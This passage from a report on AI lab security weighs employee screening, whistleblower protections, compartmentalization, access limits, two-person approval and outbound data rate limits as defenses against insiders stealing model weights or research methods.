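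The public accounts do not indicate that automated screening played any part, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the three researchers are right. Such disputes make a screen's accuracy hard to measure, because OpenAI would count the three as employees who mishandled information, while the researchers would count themselves as innocent. A developer who trained a model on a company's past dismissals would adopt the company's view in every disputed case. The model might then flag contact with an outside evaluator.

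RAND's framework introduces whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2, before behavior monitoring begins at level 3. This order is sensible because employees who have a safe way to report a concern have less reason to leak it, and the leaks that remain are more likely to be harmful. A company could also exclude messages to lawyers, regulators and approved evaluators from monitoring, and limit this exception to a list of known addresses to make it harder for a thief to exploit. If a flag concerns an employee who has criticized the company, someone outside both the security office and that employee's management could review it first.

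### Limiting what one person can reach

A company can also reduce the harm an insider could do without trying to identify insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among separate groups of people, the central principle for protecting research methods. At level 4, no single insider should be able to obtain all the secrets.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 3,000 employees can reach the weights and that the three insiders are spread evenly through the staff, so that on average one insider has access. If the company screens the 1,000 and revokes the access of everyone flagged, an average of 0.2 insiders keep access, and about ten innocent people lose it under suspicion. If the company instead limits access to the 100 people whose work most requires it, an average of 0.1 insiders keep access, and nobody comes under suspicion. Screening those 100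 as well reduces the average to 0.02 and flags one innocent person.

This comparison favors access limits because it assumes that insiders are spread evenly. If the one insider is determined to reach the weights and gets onto the shorter list, shortening it achieves nothing, but screening the 100 people on it works best in that case because one of them is an insider. If insiders are spread evenly, screening the 100 produces mostly false alarms, but the limit has already removed most of the danger. A company that does not know which is true therefore has good reason to limit access first and then screen the few who still have it.

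Requiring two people to approve access also helps. If only one of the 100 is an insider, that person has to deceive a colleague to get access. The rule works only if the colleague checks the request, and people who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data works because a model's weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At ten megabits per second, copying it out would take more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit applies to everyone equally and does not require the company to judge anyone's character.

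It does not protect a research method that someone can explain over the phone. To protect methods, the company has to limit what people know, which interferes with the research. According to RAND's study, AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Level 5 makes this difficult because nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A company that separated its teams this strictly might fall behind competitors that did not.

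Limiting each employee to one part of a project makes the whole harder to steal, but it also makes employees less likely to notice if the project as a whole is dangerous. The safety researchers who would report a concern may need broader access than almost anyone else, which puts them in the small group that the company has most reason to screen.
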